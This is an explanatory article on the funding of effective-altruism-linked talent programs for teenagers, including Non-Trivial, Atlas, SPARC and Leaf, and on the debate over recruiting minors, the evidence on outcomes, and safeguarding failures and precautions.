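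High school programs were among the areas Good Ventures was leaving, and Open Philanthropy recommended SPARC's exit grant two months later. In a December review, McIntyre blamed an unexpected funding gap on "Good Ventures' exit from high school programs." *Non-Trivial is hiring a new CEO* (2025) repeated that Good Ventures would no longer fund such programs. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) spreads a final $916,374 over two years, which covers a little more than half of each year's budget, based on the £600,000 annual figure McIntyre gave that summer.

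Good Ventures attributed all the cuts to its leaders' limited time. It had added many new areas in a couple of years, each of which took time and energy to understand, and it now wanted to focus on fewer areas that its leaders believed in more strongly. It told the grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and acknowledged that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

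The Open Philanthropy grantmaker responsible for Non-Trivial wanted the funding to continue. In a statement that McIntyre included in the review, the grantmaker described talented high school students as a neglected niche. Open Philanthropy's estimates suggested that Non-Trivial met the funder's "cost-effectiveness bar for this kind of outreach work," meaning the amount of good it required per dollar. The endorsement appeared in a fundraising appeal, and Open Philanthropy did not publish the estimates. But the grantmaker had probably seen more of Non-Trivial's accounts and alumni records than anyone else outside the organization, and had no obvious reason to praise a program that Open Philanthropy was about to stop supporting.

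The two positions are compatible. An estimate of good per dollar leaves out the time a funder's leaders spend deciding whether they are comfortable with a grant, and Good Ventures considered that time scarcer than its money. A small area can take nearly as much of that time as a large one, so on that view it makes sense to drop some small areas even if every grant in them is good value.

This reasoning doesn't explain why Good Ventures dropped high school programs, since many other small areas kept their funding. It may have had doubts about working with minors, been disappointed by Atlas, or found other causes more appealing. It has not given a reason specific to these programs. In October 2025 it reopened a few areas, including research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy. Open Philanthropy's update on the change did not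 mention high school programs.

### Who pays for the programs now

Within months, Non-Trivial found a new main funder in Carina Initiatives, which describes its purpose as building a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States. By July 2025, Carina had agreed to cover most of Non-Trivial's budget through 2027, provided it had confidence in the next chief executive. McIntyre was leaving that job to work on AI safety, as Vollmer had when Atlas closed, but stayed on Non-Trivial's board.

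Jonah Boucher now leads both Non-Trivial and Leaf, which runs five-week online courses for teenagers on subjects such as AI, biology and the mathematics of ethics. According to *Help us find and support the world's most talented* (2026), Non-Trivial has become part of Leaf's American charity, though the two still run separate programs. In 2026, 417 students completed Research Foundations and 125 completed the fellowship. The two programs together cost about $300,000, though this figure may leave out central costs such as senior staff. Even if all of that money went to the fellowship, it would be only $2,400 per fellow.

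Applications to Non-Trivial have fallen from over 25,000 in its first year of fellowships to more than 10,000 in 2024 and 3,823 for Research Foundations in 2026. The quality of applicants does not seem to have dropped, since the students admitted in 2026 had a higher median puzzle score than any earlier group. Applications may have fallen because Non-Trivial stopped reaching people who had little chance of getting in.

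Leaf and Non-Trivial have also traced what more than 500 of their alumni did next. More than 40 have been staff, organizers or fellows at an organization working on EA or AI safety, or have helped run a university EA group. That is about one in twelve, if all of them are among the 500. These outcomes are closer to what Open Philanthropy was paying for than SAT scores are. But the count combines two organizations, alumni with public achievements are easier to trace, and some had probably come across EA or AI safety before they applied.

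Leaf now raises money from parents by charging tuition on a sliding scale, with free places for families who ask. It collected $104,000 from its winter and summer courses in 2026. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* (2026) reports that tuition exceeded the direct costs of a course for the first time that winter, even though about 40% of participants paid nothing. Non-Trivial has kept its programs free and asks for donations instead. An appeal to parents on its donation page had raised $4,260 of a $50,000 goal from five supporters.

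SPARC is also still running and has scheduled its 2026 camp for late July at California State University, East Bay, according to Borderless' *SPARC*. It had $120,000 from sponsors in quantitative trading, enough to cover most or all of a camp, but was looking for other donors to avoid depending on them alone. Its classes still include AI safety, taught by people who have worked at organizations that train researchers in the field. Students can also take a class on markets from a former Jane Street trader and hear speakers from companies such as Anthropic and Citadel.

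Good Ventures had hoped that other donors would step in, and they did for Non-Trivial and SPARC. But Non-Trivial has mostly replaced one large funder with another, and SPARC is trying to avoid relying on a single industry. Of the new funders, Carina wants to develop mathematical talent and trading firms hire it, so neither has the same reason as Open Philanthropy to care whether a gifted student ends up working on catastrophic risks.

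There is no sign that Coefficient Giving has resumed grants of this kind. As of April 2026, Longterm Wiki listed no grants from it to Non-Trivial after the exit grant. That grant covers two years, until about April 2027, so Non-Trivial may still be using some of the money. Non-Trivial is recruiting for another year, with applications open until January 4, 2027.

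## The dispute over recruiting minors into causes linked to effective altruism

The forum argument over Atlas was mostly about money, but people in EA had disagreed for years about whether to recruit teenagers at all. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described the reasons for recruiting them and the risks. Shlegeris credited many of the points to Claire Zabel, who co-wrote Open Philanthropy's call for proposals ten months later.

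### The case for starting early

Students aged 16 to 18 choose their final school subjects and then a degree, and some choices make it hard to move into AI research or biosecurity later. A career lasts about 40 years, so a small change of direction at the start can affect decades of work. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024) adds that schools push clever teenagers to get into good universities but give them little help deciding what to do with their abilities.

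An Atlas fellow who had also taught at the camp applied this argument to AI in early 2023. The fellow assumed that about 60 of the first year's students planned to study mathematics, computer science or a related subject, and believed that fewer than 500 people worked full-time on AI alignment. In such a small field, a few recruits would matter. If one in ten of the 60 became researchers, the field would gain six people, or a little over 1%. The field has grown since then. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other nontechnical work.

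Recruiting people younger also means waiting longer for them to start work. Shlegeris suggested a rough way to allow for this. If work is worth 10% less for each year of delay, then a recruit who is four years younger is worth about two-thirds as much:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

A program for high school students would then need to cost about a third less per recruit than one for undergraduates, which Shlegeris thought plausible. But the result depends heavily on the 10% figure. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years might use 30%, which would make the younger recruit worth only 24% as much as an undergraduate.

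Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, doubted that EA had much advice for people this age beyond what parents and teachers already tell them, such as to go to a good university and keep up their mathematics. He thought EA's advice was more useful to someone choosing which problem to work on, when one option might be 100 times better than another by that person's own values. But he agreed that four more years to think about that choice could be valuable.

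### Whether early interest lasts

Peter Hurford, another reader, thought it would be hard to keep students interested through four years of university before they could do anything useful. The evidence on this is mixed. When Shlegeris asked a small workshop of newly committed longtermists whether they had heard of EA before they were 18, about two-thirds raised their hands. But in the movement-wide 2019 EA Survey, the most engaged respondents had first heard of EA at a median age of 22. Engagement was highest among people who got involved at 20. Those who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. Those who started at 15 or 16 were somewhat less engaged, though there were few of them.

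People who joined at 16 and then lost interest would rarely have answered that survey. Counting them requires following a whole group of students, which several projects in ordinary schools had tried to do. *High School EA Outreach* (Low et al., 2019) collected the results. An Australian charity relay, the Run to Better Days, had given talks to 35,000 people, mostly high school students. Its organizers rarely followed up with listeners and knew of only two whom a talk had greatly affected. Both were at university, and one was Peter McIntyre, who later founded Non-Trivial.

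The largest project was Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC). It began in 2016 by asking students to run clubs at their own schools. Mentors held introductory calls with 98 of them. Only 21 students are known to have finished the course, though SHIC thought the true number might be about four times higher.

In 2018 SHIC sent paid instructors into schools instead. *Students for High-Impact Charity* (Bullock, Low and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program reached 855 students at 16 Vancouver schools in the first half of the year. By December it had reached 2,580 people in 106 workshops. Just over half attended a single session of about 80 minutes, and the rest usually attended three. Most played a "giving game," in which they compared three or four charities and chose one to receive a real donation.

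Teachers liked the workshops, and students' answers moved toward SHIC's views, but few students pursued the ideas further. Three months later, SHIC emailed a survey to 662 participants, and 58 started it. Four described something they had done, such as raising money for an animal charity or eating less meat. SHIC also invited several hundred students to an advanced workshop, and five came. Two of the five returned for the next one, and nobody new joined them. In *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* (2019), Bullock and Low announced that the workshops would stop.

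Brenton Mayer, who had helped run the relay, added up the results of the projects in Low's review. The projects had taken more than five years of full-time work, and three students had joined a university EA group or changed careers as a result, which is over a year and a half of work per student. Another 10 to 20 students had cut down on meat or started fundraisers. Mayer thought university groups did much better.

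These results provide little evidence about Atlas or Non-Trivial, because SHIC taught whole classes and saw most of them only once. Shlegeris argued that a few hours of talks would do just as badly with unselected university students. Low's teaching experience supports this. Low taught a 16-hour course to 41 older students at a private girls' school in New Zealand, and two of them stayed involved. One switched from medicine to microbiology to work on public health risks. Low concluded that outreach might work if a program with a strong reputation could attract very promising students and keep them for longer, which is close to what Atlas and Non-Trivial later tried.

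Leaf ran the most relevant test in 2023. It had 755 applicants for a one-week residential program with mentoring afterward. Three months later, it compared those it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. The program had some positive effects, but fewer than Leaf had hoped for at that cost, and Leaf stopped prioritizing residential programs. This is better evidence than alumni surveys, but Leaf did not publish the size of the effects, and a three-month follow-up can't show whether any of them lasted through a degree.

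### The AI-risk essay in the Atlas application

Atlas asked applicants to analyze an essay on the risks of advanced AI. The fellow who had noted the field's small size praised this task because the chance of a $50,000 scholarship gave applicants a reason to understand the essay and build a thoughtful counterargument. Many applicants were probably Olympiad students who had never considered the subject, so even those Atlas rejected might have learned something.

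Offering a prize for careful reading is not a problem in itself. Essay contests do it all the time, and students who have to write a counterargument must at least look for weaknesses. But the prize puts pressure on applicants to agree if they think agreeing will improve their chances. Hurford had warned that good students work hard to please authority figures and may enthusiastically endorse EA ideas they don't hold very strongly. An Atlas finalist wrote on the forum that applicants didn't need to lie, but did have to shape their answers to fit the way of thinking they found on Atlas's website.

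Asking for a counterargument only partly solves this, since a shrewd applicant can raise a small objection and still accept the main point. Atlas could have let applicants choose among essays on different problems, and told them that it scored their reasoning and ignored their conclusions. It could also have had outsiders grade the answers, then checked whether it admitted skeptics as often as believers with equally good answers. It does not appear to have published such a check.

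Fellows were under less pressure once they had won. The money was theirs before the camp began, so they could have ignored the classes, though one fellow saw little of that. Most of the students this fellow stayed in touch with were still interested in AI risk, but the fellow acknowledged that they weren't a representative group. Gratitude could still have made some students reluctant to disagree with the people who had given them so much money.

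### Teaching, persuasion and recruitment

Shlegeris wrote that younger people "might be easier to convert" because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting. Several readers disliked the word "convert," which Shlegeris defended as standard marketing language. The reason Shlegeris gave is more troubling. If teenagers are easier to recruit because they are worse at judging the recruiter, the programs are taking advantage of people they ought to protect.

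One reader replied that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so EA might as well offer its own with care. Another answered that few teenagers otherwise encounter such strong and deliberate influence, and that EA's values make demands on more of a person's life than most values do. Both points have some merit. Schools, churches and sports coaches all try to shape teenagers, but parents usually know what each of them stands for.

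Students seem to vary a lot in how easily they change their minds. Sebastian Becker, a teacher in England, found that most of a class of 10- and 11-year-olds wanted to give to PlayPumps, which installed water pumps powered by a children's roundabout. After a few lessons they voted overwhelmingly for the Against Malaria Foundation instead, and Becker was surprised by how readily they accepted EA arguments. But a student who presented SHIC's material at a selective high school met much more resistance. Even some eighth graders asked whether buying less factory-farmed meat would just make it cheaper for everyone else.

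A class on AI risk could be teaching, persuasion or recruitment, depending on what its organizers want. A teacher succeeds if students understand the argument and the best replies to it, even if they all reject the argument. A persuader needs them to agree, and a recruiter needs them to act, for example by choosing a particular degree. The same class could serve all three aims, so the results a program measures are a better guide to what its organizers want than its syllabus is.

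*Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* counts it as a success that 82.5% of students changed their views on the most pressing global problems. Students rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 out of 10, up from 4.7 in the previous group. Leaf and Non-Trivial also recruit for other organizations. According to *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, a question on their application forms has brought more than 15,000 newsletter subscriptions to six groups, including 80,000 Hours. Some applicants may have signed up because they thought it would help them get in.

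The funders publicly stated that their aim was recruitment. Open Philanthropy placed its first Atlas grant under work on "growing the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks." It described its May 2023 grant to Non-Trivial in similar terms, and Good Ventures lists the same grant under "growing and empowering the EA community." But what the programs tell applicants matters more, because few 15-year-olds look up a program's grants before they apply.

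SHIC mostly avoided the words "effective altruism" in its workshops. It did not want teachers and parents to worry that it was recruiting for a movement, and it wanted to protect its own reputation and EA's if either ran into trouble. A reader called this "mildly dishonest." Low replied that the SHIC website mentioned EA and that instructors used the term in the advanced workshops. However, most students never reached those workshops, and SHIC acknowledged that leaving out the name made it harder for students to find out more. Withholding a fact from parents because it might worry them is also hard to defend.

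Leaf was more open about EA. Its *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) explains that in 2023 the pages advertising its programs did not discuss EA, but its "About" page and FAQ did. The post also reports that, of 63 British teenagers who had heard of EA before Leaf offered them a place, a third had first or mainly encountered it through Leaf or Non-Trivial.

Non-Trivial launched on the EA Forum as "an EA learning platform for teenagers," and one high school student praised it for "subtly teaching EA principles." Subtlety is less of a virtue when a lesson introduces students to a movement. The EA Forum's description of Non-Trivial later changed from introducing core EA ideas to helping teenagers start projects with a large impact, though this may only reflect the program's switch from lessons to research. An EA jobs and training board still lists the program under "Building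 effective altruism," with the title *Online incubator with mentorship*.

University groups also recruit. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* describes a seven-week introductory program at Harvard and students who have devoted their futures to preventing human extinction by AI. Those students are nearly all adults who can easily find classmates who disagree, whereas a 16-year-old at a camp far from home is a minor and can't easily find peers with other views.

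### Distress and safety

SHIC surveyed teachers about whether its workshops, which covered human extinction and sometimes included footage of factory farms, might distress students. Of the 20 who replied, one thought parts were unnecessarily distressing. Two teachers who did not fill in the survey said the extinction session was too alarmist for students of about 14. SHIC received no complaints from students or parents. Its staff suspected that the session had reassured more students than it frightened, because many had initially thought extinction much more likely than experts do.

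An afternoon at school is a mild test, though. Shlegeris worried more about students who got involved in EA or the rationality community very young. The worries were that the rationality community might leave them feeling isolated, EA might draw them away from their intellectual hobbies, and thinking about AI risk might disorient them. A former ESPR student called the camp incredibly positive but knew others who had bad experiences, mostly with the rationality material. Leaf found some anecdotal evidence that its 2022 residential program had overwhelmed students. Non-Trivial says nobody reported harm from the content, ideology or people in Research Foundations through its feedback or anonymous forms in early 2026. However, 115 of the 532 students it accepted did not finish, and they may have been less likely to fill in a form.

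The best-documented safety failure was at ESPR in 2017, when Open Philanthropy was funding the camp. CFAR, which helped run it, allowed a man to assist even though many of its staff thought he was manipulative at times and dismissive of ordinary ethics. He persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director whether he could invite a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man. Other staff stepped in, and by then the student had decided not to go. In 2018 several people publicly accused the man of abuse, and CFAR found it credible that he had abused at least two partners. CFAR told the ESPR students and their parents. CFAR does not believe he harmed any of the students, and the student he invited agrees.

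CFAR admitted that it had spent little time vetting volunteers. Staff had kept the man away from some other events, but they decided case by case, without a formal policy. A complaints panel that CFAR had set up heard allegations against him in January 2018 but advised against a ban. CFAR later disbanded the panel and made it easier for staff to veto invitations. Camps like these rely on close friendships between students and instructors, and friends find it hard to suspect each other, so independent checks are more important.

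Online programs avoid the dangers of shared housing and travel, but adults can still contact students privately. SHIC decided against messaging students on social media partly for this reason. Leaf's staff list on Manifund, a fundraising site, includes a safeguarding lead.

### Non-Trivial's safeguards

Non-Trivial has described its precautions in more detail than most. Its 2024 review of participants' independence focused particularly on ideas associated with EA. According to *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*, the organization then rewrote its worksheets and curriculum, added more criticism of EA, and held events and online discussions about that criticism. It also changed its prize rules so that judges would not favor any cause. Lawyers reviewed its risk assessments.

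The prize rule deals with the same problem as the Atlas essay. If students believed that a project on AI safety was more likely to win than one on dengue fever, the prize money would influence their choice of subject. Non-Trivial could check whether the rule works by having outside experts score the projects without knowing the winners, then comparing how often equally good projects win across causes.

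To measure students' independence, Non-Trivial planned to ask fellows in 2025 whether they "felt empowered" to choose their research problem. This is worth asking, but skillfully persuaded people also feel that they made up their own minds. A better test would have students write the strongest case against the program's ideas, both before and after attending, and have outsiders grade the answers. If students improved at this and still disagreed with one another, the added criticism was probably working. If nearly all of them ended up sharing the funder's priorities, that would be a warning sign but not proof of pressure, since good arguments also change minds.

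Former fellows could speak more freely once they no longer needed a reference or a prize, so Non-Trivial could ask them at 21 or 22 whether they had known who paid for the program and why, and whether they had felt free to disagree. The risk assessments need a different kind of check, because a lawyer can confirm that the procedures are sound but not that staff follow them. Recording how many concerns students and staff raise, including minor ones, and how quickly someone deals with them would help with this. If a program works with hundreds of teenagers and receives no complaints, it may be very safe, or its students may not trust the complaint form.
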